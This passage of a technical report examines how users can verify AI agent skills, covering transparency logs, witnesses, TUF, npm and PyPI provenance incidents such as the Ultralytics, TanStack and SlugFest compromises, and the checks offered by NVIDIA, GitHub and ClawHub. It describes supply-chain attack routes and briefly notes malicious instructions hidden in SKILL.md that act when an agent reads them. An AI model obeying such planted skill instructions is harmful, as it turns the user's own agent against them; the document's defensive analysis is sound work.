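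Neither proof prevents the operator from adding a second entry for invoice-reader 1.1 with a different digest. Both entries would have valid inclusion proofs, so somebody has to check the log for duplicates. *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a talk at the Open Source Summit North America, assigns this task to anyone who can see the log.

### Witnesses against a second history

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, showing the targeted company the one with the altered release and everyone else the one without it. Each log would be consistent with its own past, so every proof would succeed. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party unless another mechanism exposes the split.

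One such mechanism is a witness, an independent service that receives each new checkpoint from a log with a consistency proof. The witness compares the checkpoint with the last one it signed for that log and adds its own signature if the new tree extends the old one. It has to store only the latest checkpoint, so it is cheap to run. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds witnesses to a small online directory of encryption keys. The directory uses three witnesses, run by different organisations, and users require signatures from two of them. Witnessing adds less than a second to each new entry.

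The number of signatures matters. With n witnesses, if users require u signatures and the people who inspect the log require m, the two groups of signers must share at least

u + m − n

witnesses. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so everyone in the overlap would have to be dishonest for a split to succeed. Valsorda gives the example of ten witnesses with users requiring three signatures, and calculates that inspectors then need eight. The overlap is 3 + 8 − 10 = 1.

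Valsorda overstates the system's safety for both of these examples by describing it as safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. If users and inspectors each accept two signatures out of three, one dishonest witness can sign both histories while the operator shows each of the two honest witnesses a different one. If inspectors required all three signatures, the operator would need two dishonest witnesses.

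### Someone has to read the log

Witnesses do not judge the entries, so if a thief releases a malicious invoice-reader 1.2 with the author's credentials, every witness will sign the checkpoint that contains it. The author, or a monitoring service working for them, still has to spot the malicious release. According to Sigsum, a project for logging signed checksums, a key's owner who sees an unexpected entry can tell that someone has compromised their signing system.

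A monitor for invoice-reader could be a short program that checks the log every hour for new entries with the skill's name and compares them with the author's own list of releases. Most authors won't run one, so a skill registry would need something like gopherwatch and Source Spotter, which watch Go's log and send alerts.

A monitor also has to check how recent its checkpoint is. Valsorda's first version lacked this check, so the operator could have hidden a new entry from monitors by serving them an old checkpoint. The corrected version uses the timestamps in the witnesses' signatures for this check.

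Monitoring finds an attack only after publication. A user who installs the false 1.2 five minutes after its release gets a valid inclusion proof along with the malware. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* therefore ties a log's value to how quickly someone notices a problem and acts on it. A short delay before installation would also give the author time to object.

### The Go checksum database

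The Go programming language has had a log of this kind since 2019. It holds digests for public Go modules, which are packages of source code, and the standard go command checks downloads against it by default. *Proposal: Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) defines a correct download as "the same code everyone else downloads". This definition does not depend on who wrote the code, so module authors need no signing keys. It also applies to the authors, who should not be able to change a version's files after releasing it.

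Go projects already had a file called go.sum with a digest for each dependency, but the go command had nothing to check the first download against. The database closes that gap as follows:

1. The go command asks the database about a module version that is missing from go.sum.
2. If the log has no entry for that version, the database downloads the module itself and adds one.
3. The database returns the entry, its position in the log and a signed root.
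4. The go command checks that the entry is in the tree and that the tree extends the last one it saw. The Go Blog confirms that it makes both checks before adding anything to go.sum.
5. It compares the logged digest with the digest of the files it downloaded.

If the database cannot supply an entry, the installation fails. Cox and Valsorda chose this strict rule because an attacker could otherwise make any module appear genuine by blocking the connection. The command also stores the last signed root where the ordinary clean-up command does not delete it, because it can't detect a rewritten history without the old root.

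The designers considered having several independent servers vote on each digest. They rejected this because it would take more resources and still not reveal an attack on a majority of the servers. With a log, an operator who shows one user a forked history has to keep showing it to that user and nobody else. If the operator slips once, the user gets two contradictory signed roots, which prove misconduct. The 2019 design relied on download proxies run by other organisations to make such slips likely, because users can fetch the log through a proxy and compare.

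Like Go modules, most skills are in public repositories, and few authors sign them. A skill log could therefore start without any work by authors. The operator would fetch each release, compute its folder digest and log it, and installers would compare the digest of each download with the logged one. Many skills have no version numbers, so the log would have to use commits instead. The log would include malicious files as well as harmless ones.

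### Withheld updates and old versions

An inclusion proof does not show that an entry is the newest one. Valsorda acknowledges this limit for both the key directory and Go. A registry that offers the flawed invoice-reader 1.0 as the current version could still prove that 1.0 is in the log.

The Update Framework, or TUF, was designed for this problem. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides the registry's signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

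| Role | What it signs | What this hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all the roles | Continued use of a replaced key |
| Targets | The digest and size of every file on offer | Altered files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Mixing lists from different dates |
| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the current snapshot | Presenting an old snapshot as current |

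Every signed document has a version number and an expiry date. If the release of invoice-reader 1.1 changes the snapshot from version 41 to version 42, an installer that has already received version 42 will reject version 41. This prevents a rollback attack, in which an attacker passes off old software as new. An attacker could instead mount a freeze attack by continuing to send the documents that were current before 1.1 came out. This works only until the timestamp document expires, when the installer stops and reports the problem. If timestamps expire after one day, the attacker can hide 1.1 for about a day. An installer on a new machine has no earlier version number to compare against, so it depends on the expiry date alone.

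The timestamp key has to stay online because an automated process re-signs the document continually. TUF recommends keeping the root, targets and snapshot keys offline. Someone who stole only the timestamp key could prolong a freeze until the snapshot expired, but could not add a malicious skill.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls constant re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a narrow threat. Re-signing also means that no installer can update if the automated process breaks down for longer than the expiry period. It is probably still worthwhile for skills, because an attacker who can hide an update can also hide the news that a skill is malicious.

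*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a simpler defence. Each skill's signed manifest contains a number that rises with every release, and the runtime rejects an old manifest once it has received a newer one. This prevents a rollback on a machine that already has 1.1, but a machine that never received 1.1 will still accept 1.0. An author who wants to return to the text of 1.0 must release it again under a higher number. TUF's version numbers apply instead to the registry's lists, so a user can still choose the old skill if the current list includes it.

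TUF does not protect users from a dishonest registry. An operator with all the keys can sign two different, complete sets of documents and send one to a single company and the other to everyone else. A registry could make this detectable by entering every snapshot in a witnessed log.

### Rules for versions, names and withdrawals

These proofs are easiest to use if the registry lets nobody, including the author, change a version after its release. Even a corrected spelling mistake in SKILL.md should get a new version number. Outsiders can then use a log to enforce the rule, because any second digest for the same name and version is a violation, and a monitor does not have to judge the author's reasons.

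The registry should apply the rule to the public name, not to an internal record of the skill. Otherwise a stranger who registers a deleted name could reuse its old version numbers for different files. The simplest protection is to retire deleted names permanently, but then someone could register hundreds of good names and delete them, making them unavailable to everyone. If names include the publisher's account, a retired name affects only that account, provided the account name is never reissued either. Without that condition, a stranger could register an abandoned account name, as was possible on GitHub.

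When a release turns out to be harmful, the registry should stop distributing it without erasing the fact that it existed. *AgentHub* (2025), a prototype registry for complete agents, records changes of status as a series of permanent events instead of overwriting a single label. For invoice-reader, the log might continue like this:

```
entry 5    publish    invoice-reader 1.1   <folder digest>
entry 9    withdraw   invoice-reader 1.1   malware
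entry 10   publish    invoice-reader 1.2   <folder digest>
```

The registry can delete the harmful files and keep only these lines. Installers would refuse version 1.1 from then on, and its digest would remain on record for users and researchers. A withdrawal should name one version, so the registry can remove a bad release without taking down the author's good ones.

An old inclusion proof for entry 5 remains valid after the withdrawal, so an installer that checks only that proof would still accept version 1.1. The installer also needs a current list of withdrawn versions, and TUF's expiry dates would prevent an attacker from withholding that list indefinitely.

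### Private skills, personal data and offline use

A lookup reveals which skill a user is about to install. For a company's private skills, even the name could be confidential. In Go, users list the private names that the `go` command must never look up. If they forget one, the command sends the name to the database, the lookup fails, and the installation stops with an error. The name has leaked by then, but the user learns of the mistake and can correct it.

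Lookups of public skills also create a record of what each user installs. A company can hide this by sending all requests through its own proxy, or by downloading the whole log and checking it locally. At Cox and Valsorda's estimate of 200 bytes per entry, ten million skill releases would take up 2 gigabytes, which is practical for a company but excessive for someone with three skills on a laptop.

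Nobody can remove an entry from the log without breaking the consistency proofs, so personal data must stay out of it. Anyone can hash a list of likely email addresses and look for matches, so ordinary hashing doesn't protect them. Valsorda instead uses a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. If a user asks for deletion, the operator stops giving out the hash for that user's address. The entry remains, but only someone who saved the hash earlier can still connect it to the person.

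A vandal could also put abusive text into a permanent log through a free-text field. Valsorda's log stores digests of the submitted keys and keeps the keys themselves in an ordinary database, where they can be deleted. Skill names and descriptions would need similar treatment. The operator must not lose the original text by accident, though, because monitors could not tell the loss from an attempt to hide a malicious entry.

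An installer can verify a skill without a connection if the registry sends the sibling digests, the checkpoint and the witnesses' signatures along with it. But a machine that stays offline can't receive notice of new releases or withdrawals, and TUF forbids installers to trust expired documents. A sensible compromise would be to enforce the expiry date when a user installs or updates a skill, and to let skills already on the machine keep running with a warning that the withdrawal list is out of date.

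### Transparency logs built for skills

At least one project, SkillLedger, has built a log specifically for skills. This open-source toolkit by Rishikesh Ranjan and other contributors packs a skill into an archive, signs it through Sigstore and enters it in a public log. Its installation hooks for Claude Code, OpenClaw and other runtimes reject skills that fail verification. The log uses Tessera, the same software as Valsorda's key directory.

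SkillLedger has published no figures for logged skills or users, and its documentation does not mention independent witnesses. SkillLedger encourages organisations to host the whole system themselves. That suits private skills, but a company that checks only its own log cannot tell whether outsiders received the same files. The documentation also repeats the claim that attackers silently swapped existing skills on ClawHub, but Koi's report does not support it.

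Other work is at the research stage. Bhardwaj lists a log of skill publications as a future addition to SkillFortify. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) uses a log for a different purpose, to prevent cheating in tests of a skill's usefulness. Its prototype logs the skill's digest before the examiner commits to the test settings and a secret number. The test questions depend on that number and on a public random value generated afterwards, so the skill's author cannot fit the skill to the questions and the examiner cannot choose questions to suit the skill. The log also reveals any test that an examiner starts and then abandons. Any append-only log would work, including one that a registry already kept for its releases.

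## How well have signatures and provenance records worked for software packages?

Software package registries have used signed provenance records long enough for attackers to test them. The records have helped investigators work out how attackers published malicious releases, and trusted publishing has let projects stop storing upload passwords. Neither has stopped attackers from publishing through a project's own repository, which they did repeatedly on npm in 2026. The standard install commands also make little use of the signatures or records.

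### What npm, PyPI and RubyGems sign

RubyGems is the main registry for the Ruby language, whose packages are called gems.

| | npm | PyPI | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record states | Source repository, commit and build workflow | Which trusted publisher uploaded the file | Which workflow signed the gem |
| Who signs | The workflow, through Sigstore, and the registry | The workflow, through Sigstore | The workflow, through Sigstore |
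| Is it automatic? | Yes, with trusted publishing from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab | Yes, with trusted publishing and the standard GitHub upload action | From the 4.1 series of the RubyGems tool, on GitHub only |
| Does the ordinary install command check it? | No, users run `npm audit signatures` separately | Apparently not | Apparently not |

npm introduced provenance in April 2023 as an option that authors had to switch on, according to Nesbitt. In July 2025 GitHub, which owns npm, made it the default for trusted publishing. npm still generates no provenance for releases from private repositories or from the build service CircleCI, and authors can turn it off. A missing record is therefore not proof of an attack, and an installer that rejected every release without one would block many honest authors.

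PyPI's attestations, available to everyone since November 2024, cover less than npm's. They identify the workflow that uploaded a file but do not describe the build. PyPI's rules also allow an attestation to be added later to a file that was uploaded without one.

RubyGems moved more slowly. Its servers have accepted attestations since November 2024, but its developers merged automatic signing only in April 2026. RubyGems also has an older certificate-based signing system, which its own guide describes as rarely used. The install command checks those signatures only if the user adds an option.

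None of the three registries appears to have published a 2026 figure for how much of its catalogue has provenance. Any such figure would depend heavily on whether it measured packages or downloads. A few popular packages account for a large share of downloads, so provenance could cover most downloads but very few packages.

For years, PyPI let authors upload PGP signatures made with keys they managed themselves. It stopped accepting them in May 2023. Very few files had a signature. An audit that month could meaningfully verify only about a third of the keys used in the previous three years, and many keys were missing from the public directories where users would look for them. PyPI also kept no record of which key belonged to which project, so even when a signature was valid, users still had to find out who had made it.

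### The Ultralytics compromise, December 2024

Ultralytics is a Python package for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker released four versions of it that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 appeared on the evening of 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours, and that 8.3.42 followed the next day and stayed up for an hour. The attacker released two more, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, on 7 December.

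The first two versions came from the project's real release workflow. The attacker had tampered with a cache, which holds files that GitHub keeps between workflow runs to save time. The workflow built the package with the altered files and signed it as usual, so both versions had valid attestations.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how the attestations and Sigstore's public logs narrowed the search considerably. They showed that the releases had come through the workflow, not from somebody with an upload token, so the malicious code must have been in the repository already or entered during the build. Investigators later traced it to the cache.

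The second pair of versions had no attestations, and no activity in the repository explained them. The attacker had uploaded them with a PyPI token that the workflow could still read, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Without the attestations on the earlier versions, investigators might have spent time looking for a second flaw in the workflow.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". According to Socket's *Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build PyPI's attestations, replied that the compromised packages had valid attestations. These correctly recorded that the Ultralytics workflow had published the packages.

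The records were less useful for detecting the attack. A monitor could have noticed that 8.3.45 lacked the attestation its predecessors had, but 8.3.41 looked normal in every field. The records didn't block any of the malicious releases because no common installer required them. If pip had required attestations from projects that normally supplied them, it would have blocked the second pair of releases but accepted the first. PyPI expects attacks like the second to become less effective once installers record the provenance they expect.

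Trusted publishing can prevent that second kind of attack more directly by removing the need for a permanent token that could be stolen, but many projects still have one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malicious releases of two popular packages, litellm and telnyx, after a compromised dependency exposed an API token. A project gets the full benefit of trusted publishing only if it also revokes its old tokens. npm also lets owners block token uploads.

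### Malicious npm releases with valid provenance, 2026

On 11 May 2026 an attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which reports on the project's own postmortem, says this took six minutes. The malware was a worm, and it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA describes how the attacker got in:

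1. The attacker proposed a change to the TanStack repository. A workflow that measured file sizes ran the proposed code with the repository's own privileges.
2. The code altered a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files. The attacker's code took the workflow's identity token from memory and published straight to npm, skipping the workflow's own publishing step.

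The TanStack attacker extracted a trusted publishing credential, although GitHub had said in July 2025 that these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The credential was short-lived, but this gave little protection because the attack took six minutes.

The attestations listed the correct repository and workflow, the main branch and GitHub's own build machines. A user who checked all of these against the expected values would have accepted the malware. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims and says the attack reached it the same day. The security company Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with code delivered to Grafana's users.

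Several reports described the packages as having provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3, the highest. According to the SLSA project, npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 adds the isolation between builds discussed earlier and prevents builds from accessing the signing credentials. The project argues that a platform meeting Level 3 would have stopped this attack. That seems right for the part of the attack that went through the cache. But the project acknowledges that the careless workflow in the first step is outside SLSA's scope, and attackers have used the same mistake to steal ordinary credentials.

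Both workflow runs that published malware ended in failure, which was a sign of trouble visible outside the attestation. A test had caught a problem, but the packages were already public by then. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something. This would have shortened the time users were exposed, but it could not have prevented the release, because 84 versions were published in six minutes.

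In the Red Hat attack on 1 June, somebody used a maintainer's account to publish packages from temporary branches. BoostSecurity counts more than 30 packages containing a credential-stealing worm, and *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 32. These packages too had valid provenance, but it recorded a temporary branch where a user would expect main. An installer that checked for the expected branch would have rejected the Red Hat packages but accepted the TanStack ones.

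The problem continued into the autumn. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance.

GitHub responded mostly by changing what workflows and installers may do:

- In June 2026, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing the caches they share with others, which closes the route used against TanStack.
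- For trusted publishers set up since 3 September, npm by default only stages a release, meaning that it holds the release until a maintainer approves it. Owners can still choose to allow direct publishing.
- Maintainers can approve a staged release only after a malware scan, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).
- GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would no longer run a dependency's installation scripts unless the project allows them.

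Staging would probably have made the biggest difference to TanStack, since the stolen token could not have approved a release. Staging still relies on the maintainer to recognize a release they did not start.

### SlugFest and the reuse of repository names

In June 2026, Bloom Security reported a flaw, which it called SlugFest, in npm's trusted publishing. "Slug" is GitHub's term for a repository's owner and name, such as acme/invoice-reader. When a package's owner set up trusted publishing, npm stored the slug. GitHub's tokens also contain the permanent ID numbers of the repository and its owner, but npm did not check them.

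*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes how a stranger could publish new versions of a package without stealing any credential. If the owner renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, the old slug could become available. The stranger could then create a repository there and add a workflow file with the right filename. The malicious release would also have a valid attestation, with the slug that users expected to see. Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package of its own.

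The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the attack worked only if nobody had yet published the package from the trusted repository. GitHub also permanently retires some popular names when their owner's account disappears. Bloom counted only the slugs it could have claimed, and still found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. These packages are a tiny share of the millions on npm, and they averaged only several hundred downloads a month each.

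GitHub confirmed the flaw within three days. According to Bloom, it stopped replying after 8 July and left six further messages unanswered. On 2 October it announced the rule mentioned earlier, that new trusted publishing settings expire after 48 hours unless a successful release ties them to the repository's permanent identity. npm also began to reject tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments, which any visitor can write on most public repositories.

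The expiry rule greatly reduces the danger, because a slug would now have to pass to a new owner within two days, but some danger remains. According to npm's manual, npm does not verify the settings when the owner saves them, so if an owner mistypes the repository's name, a stranger could register the mistyped name and publish first. Looking up the permanent number when the owner saves the settings would be a more complete fix. GitHub did not say in its statement whether npm had also bound older settings that owners had already used, and Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

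### Why projects find SLSA difficult

These incidents involved projects that had adopted provenance. Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain Security*, looked at what makes adoption hard. They collected 1,523 issues (bug reports, questions and suggestions) that mentioned SLSA, from 233 GitHub repositories between June 2021 and September 2023. A statistical program sorted the issues into topics, which the researchers grouped under four obstacles:

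| Obstacle | Issues | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Complex implementation | 901 | Tools that fail silently, or that break after an update |
| Unclear communication | 357 | Undefined terms, including "provenance" and "attestation" |
| Limited feasibility | 219 | No agreed place to store attestations, no second person to review changes |
| Unclear relevance | 46 | Uncertainty about which attacks SLSA stops |

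The counts are approximate because the researchers read and coded only 179 of the issues by hand, about 20 for each of nine topic groups, and the program assigned the rest. The repositories belonged to the SLSA project or used its tools, so the study provides little evidence about the much larger number of projects that never tried SLSA.

Still, the complaints are specific and believable. One developer got the official tool to run but could not work out how to enter the finished file's location, even after trying several kinds of path. Others worried that the records might expose usernames and login details. The developers' suggestions included simpler ways to generate provenance, and npm's 2025 default is one. The study's data predates that change, so implementation is probably a smaller obstacle now for packages on npm and PyPI.

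### Which of these results apply to skills?

The package attacks should work much the same way against any skill released through a GitHub workflow. If an attacker takes over the workflow for invoice-reader, the malicious release will have a valid attestation. If the author leaves an old upload token active, anyone who steals it can upload a release without going through the workflow. Holzbauer and colleagues showed with abandoned GitHub accounts that name reuse already threatens skills, so skill registries should store each repository's permanent ID number from the start. PyPI's experience with PGP suggests that a registry gains little by storing authors' signatures unless it records whose key to expect.

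Other results may not carry over, because many skills have no release workflow. Their authors edit files in a repository and users download whatever is there, so there is no build to record. Some developers in the SLSA study had a similar problem, because the official tool did not support projects without a build.

For these skills, evidence about each commit would be more useful than evidence about a build. SLSA covers this in a separate set of requirements, the Source Track, which records who made a change, whether the branch was protected and whether the change met the project's review rules. Many skills probably have a single author, though, and the study found that open-source projects with one maintainer struggle to find a second reviewer.

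A tampered build is easier to detect in a skill than in a package. Comparing the skill with its source commit, as described earlier, would catch a file added through a poisoned cache. Few users can check a JavaScript package this way, because the build often changes the form of the code. The comparison would not help if the attacker changed the repository itself, as the TrojanPony attacker did.

npm's new restriction on installation scripts has no real equivalent for skills. A malicious package often does its damage during installation, and npm can simply decline to run the script. A malicious instruction in SKILL.md takes effect later, when the agent reads it, and the runtime cannot ignore the text without making the skill useless. Malware scanning before release is also likely to be less reliable for instructions in ordinary prose than for code.

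Provenance can help an investigation, but someone has to start one. PyPI's staff, volunteers and outside researchers were examining the Ultralytics releases while the attack was still under way. On skills.sh, the altered Paperclip skills stayed up for about three weeks. Provenance would have made it easier to investigate those skills, but the investigation might not have started any sooner.

Finally, when an agent installs a skill, there may be no one present to look at a provenance badge. Zorz reports Bloom's estimate, based on records from dozens of organisations, that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and nearly 350 on a developer's. If agents choose skills at anything like that rate, the installer will have to check provenance automatically. Signing will have to be automatic too, because the developers in the SLSA study found it difficult and many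 skill authors are not developers.

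## What can a user verify in today's skill registries?

In late 2026, only NVIDIA, among four major skill distributors, documented a publisher's signature that covered the whole skill folder and that users could check themselves. GitHub's installer records which repository a skill came from and lets users pin a release, but GitHub does not vet the skills. ClawHub scans each release and gives users its own verdict. skills.sh is an index that links to repositories and shows the opinions of three security companies.

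### NVIDIA's signed catalogue

NVIDIA copies skills every day from its product teams' repositories into the public NVIDIA/skills repository. Before publishing each skill, it scans the skill with SkillSpector, adds a skill card and signs the folder. NVIDIA defines "verified" as "cataloged, scanned, signed, and documented with a skill card". This definition does not require testing how well the skill works, though NVIDIA planned to add such a test later. NVIDIA described the signing as a public experiment.

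The signature is a separate file, skill.oms.sig, at the top of the skill's folder. It covers everything else in the folder. To check a skill, the user:

1. downloads the folder, including the signature
2. downloads NVIDIA's root certificate, nv-agent-root-cert.pem, which is the trust anchor
3. installs a verifier, such as the Python program model-signing
4. runs this command, shown here for cuOpt, an NVIDIA skill that plans delivery routes:

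```
model_signing verify certificate cuopt \
  --certificate-chain nv-agent-root-cert.pem \
  --signature cuopt/skill.oms.sig
```

If the check succeeds, someone with a certificate from that root signed exactly these files. But the command does not specify which skill or version the user expected. If a download site offered an old release of cuOpt with its old signature, the check would probably succeed, and the user would have to notice the old version number in the skill card.

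NVIDIA recommends running the check on the final installed folder, and again after any local change. In the documented procedure, no installer runs the check automatically, so the protection depends on users remembering to run it.

### Strict checking and the root certificate

The command above is strict. Both example commands in NVIDIA's announcement add `--ignore-unsigned-files`, the setting described earlier that accepts extra files:

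| Change after signing | Strict check | With `--ignore-unsigned-files` |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits extract.py | Fails | Fails |
| Someone deletes tax-codes.md | Fails | Fails |
| Someone adds csv.py | Fails | Succeeds |

The looser check still offers some protection against additions. An agent normally needs a reason to open a new file, and if the attacker has to edit SKILL.md to give it one, the check detects that edit. But some added files take effect without such an edit. For example, Python would load the false csv.py described earlier even if SKILL.md and extract.py were unchanged.

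In its documentation, NVIDIA allows the setting when an organisation deliberately permits extra files. An organisation could instead keep its own notes on a skill in another folder and leave strict checking on.

The root certificate is a bigger weakness for new users. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download it from the main branch of NVIDIA/skills, which also holds the skills and their signatures. An intruder who could change that branch could alter a skill, sign it under a new root certificate, and replace the original skill, signature and certificate. A new user who followed the instructions would then download files that match each other, and even the strict check would succeed.

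Anyone who had saved the genuine certificate before the intrusion would see the check fail if they used that copy, but running the documented download command again would overwrite it with the intruder's certificate. NVIDIA tells users in its checklist to confirm that the certificate comes from the expected publisher, but the guide gives no second source to compare it with.

For a new user, the signature mainly protects against changes made outside the repository. This is useful because people often get skills from catalogues, mirrors and colleagues. A user could use the certificate from NVIDIA's repository to check a copy of the cuOpt skill from somewhere else. A new user who downloads from the repository itself relies on NVIDIA's control of its GitHub account, as they would without a signature.

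NVIDIA could reduce this dependence by publishing the certificate's digest on its own website or by persuading installer developers to include the certificate. A company that uses many NVIDIA skills can reduce its own dependence now by obtaining the certificate once, confirming its digest with NVIDIA through another channel, and distributing that copy to its staff.

### GitHub's gh skill

In April 2026 GitHub released a preview of gh skill, a command that finds, installs, updates and publishes skills in GitHub repositories. GitHub warns that it does not verify these skills and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts. It recommends reading a skill with `gh skill preview` before installing it.

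When gh skill installs a skill, it writes three facts into the frontmatter of SKILL.md:

- the repository
- the ref, meaning the branch, tag or commit
- the tree SHA, which is git's own digest of the skill's folder

Git computes a tree SHA from the name, mode and digest of every item in the folder, so the SHA changes if someone edits a script, adds a file or makes a data file executable. Many repositories still use SHA-1, and their tree SHAs share its weakness.

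The update command compares the recorded tree SHA with the current one in the repository, so it finds a changed skill even if the author forgot to change the version number. However, GitHub does not describe any comparison between the record and the files on the user's disk. If another program edited extract.py on the user's laptop, the record in SKILL.md would stay the same.

The record is also ordinary text that anyone can write. GitHub put it inside SKILL.md so that it would travel with the skill when people copy or reorganise their folders. A false record would travel just as well. Someone could paste the details of a famous repository into a malicious skill and pass the folder on. A cautious recipient can check the record in a clone of the named repository, using an ordinary git command:

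```
git rev-parse v1.2.0:skills/invoice-reader
```

This prints the tree SHA for that folder at version 1.2.0. If it equals the recorded value, the named repository did contain a folder with that digest. The recipient still has to compare the files, because a fraudster could have copied a correct record into a different skill.

Users can pin a skill to a tag or a commit, and the update command then skips it. Pinning to a commit is safer because someone could move a tag, unless the author has turned on immutable releases. Nobody, including the repository's administrators, can alter an immutable release after publication.

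GitHub says this leaves users who pin by tag "fully protected" if someone takes over the repository. That holds for releases that existed before the takeover, but an intruder could still publish a new one. Running `gh skill update --all` would then install it without a confirmation prompt for anyone who hadn't pinned the skill.

According to GitHub's *gh skill publish*, the publishing command checks the skill's name and frontmatter, asks for a version tag and creates a release. It offers to turn on immutable releases, but they are optional. It also looks for tag protection and automatic scans for secrets and code flaws, which GitHub recommends but does not require. The author does not sign the skill's folder during any of these steps.

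### What gh skill does to an earlier signature

The record that gh skill adds has an awkward side effect for signed skills. Suppose the author of invoice-reader signed a manifest containing the digest of SKILL.md, and a user then installed the skill with gh skill. In simplified form, the file changes like this:

```
As signed                       As installed
---                             ---
name: invoice-reader            name: invoice-reader
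description: Reads invoices     description: Reads invoices
---                             metadata:
                                  (repository, ref, tree SHA)
                                ---
```

The installed SKILL.md contains extra bytes, so its digest no longer matches the one in the manifest. The script and the tax codes still match, but the skill as a whole fails verification. The setting `--ignore-unsigned-files` doesn't change this result, because SKILL.md is signed.

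This probably affects NVIDIA's skills, because NVIDIA/skills keeps each skill in a subfolder of `skills`, a layout that gh skill looks for. If a user installed the cuOpt skill with gh skill and then followed NVIDIA's advice to verify the installed folder, the check would probably fail even without an attack. The conflict follows from how the two tools work, but neither GitHub's announcement nor NVIDIA's guide mentions it.

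The recorded tree SHA has the same limitation. It is the hash of the folder before gh skill added the record, so recomputing it from the installed folder gives a different value. No tool could fix this by recording a different hash, because a file cannot contain its own digest.

False alarms like this are harmful because they teach users to ignore failures. There are several ways around the problem:

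- The user can verify the signature on a fresh clone and then install from that commit. This checks the download but not later changes on the disk.
- A verifier can remove the added lines before hashing. It has to restore the original file exactly, and a program that rewrites the frontmatter may also change spacing or quotation marks.
- A verifier can fetch the original release, check its signature, and compare it with the installed files, allowing only the three added facts.
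- GitHub could store the record in a lockfile outside the skill's folder.

Keeping the record in the lockfile is the cleanest solution for signatures, but someone who copied the skill would not get the record. Moving the record to a new file inside the folder would not be enough, because a strict check would reject the added file.

### How ClawHub publishes a skill

ClawHub keeps copies of most of the skills it offers. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, when somebody uploads a skill, ClawHub checks that their token allows them to publish for the chosen owner, validates the files and metadata, and stores the release as pending. It then runs automated security checks on that exact upload. Other users cannot find, install or download the release until the checks succeed. ClawHub does not publish it if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time.

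A hold like this would have been more useful than signatures against ClawHavoc, whose skills were malicious from their first release. But it can only stop what the scanners detect, and it has exceptions. ClawHub lists some skills without storing their files and sends users to GitHub for the files. OpenClaw users can install one of these skills before its scan finishes by adding `--force-install`.

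OpenClaw's client also checks ClawHub's security verdict before it downloads a skill. It refuses skills that ClawHub has marked as malicious or blocked. If the verdict calls for a review, the client prints ClawHub's summary and continues the installation. Skills from official publishers bypass this check, so someone who stole an official publisher's token would face one fewer obstacle than someone who stole an ordinary publisher's token.

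A user can inspect a skill without installing it. OpenClaw's *CLI*, a manual from July 2026, documents an inspect command that lists a version's files and prints the raw text of any text file up to 200 kilobytes, including SKILL.md, scripts and reference documents.

### What ClawHub's verification result means

The command `openclaw skills verify` asks ClawHub about a particular version of a skill. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* gives the conditions for a positive answer:

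- ClawHub has generated a skill card for the version
- ClawHub's moderation has not blocked the skill as malware
- ClawHub's main scan, ClawScan, found the version clean

None of these conditions involves a signature, so an unsigned skill can pass. In the documentation shipped with version 2026.6.9, OpenClaw called unsigned signatures "informational unless ClawHub policy changes". That sentence was no longer on that page by late November, but the conditions still did not require a signature.

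OpenClaw describes verification as a decision by ClawHub's server, so the user has to trust the registry's answer. An intruder who controlled the server could return a positive answer for any skill. A signature would let the user check the files against a key without asking the registry again. ClawHub does supply the full reports from two supporting scanners when it still has them, so a user can read some of the evidence.

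The verdict also applies to the version on ClawHub more than to the files on the user's machine. The client reads a file in the installed skill to find the skill's registry and version, then requests the verdict for that version. If something had altered extract.py after installation, the three conditions would still hold.

ClawHub can change a skill's folder by adding the generated card, skill-card.md. OpenClaw says it does not reject a skill just because this card changes the folder's digest. But if an author signed invoice-reader before uploading it, a strict check could fail on the installed copy. The looser check would succeed, unlike with gh skill, because the card is a new file and the signed files are unchanged.

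OpenClaw records digests of a skill's files at installation and compares the files with them before an update. If they differ, it does not update the skill unless the user adds `--force`. This is meant to preserve the user's own edits, but the check does not distinguish those from an attacker's, so a malicious program that altered extract.py would also stop the skill from updating. If a user has not edited the skill, a refused update is therefore a warning and a reason to inspect the changes.

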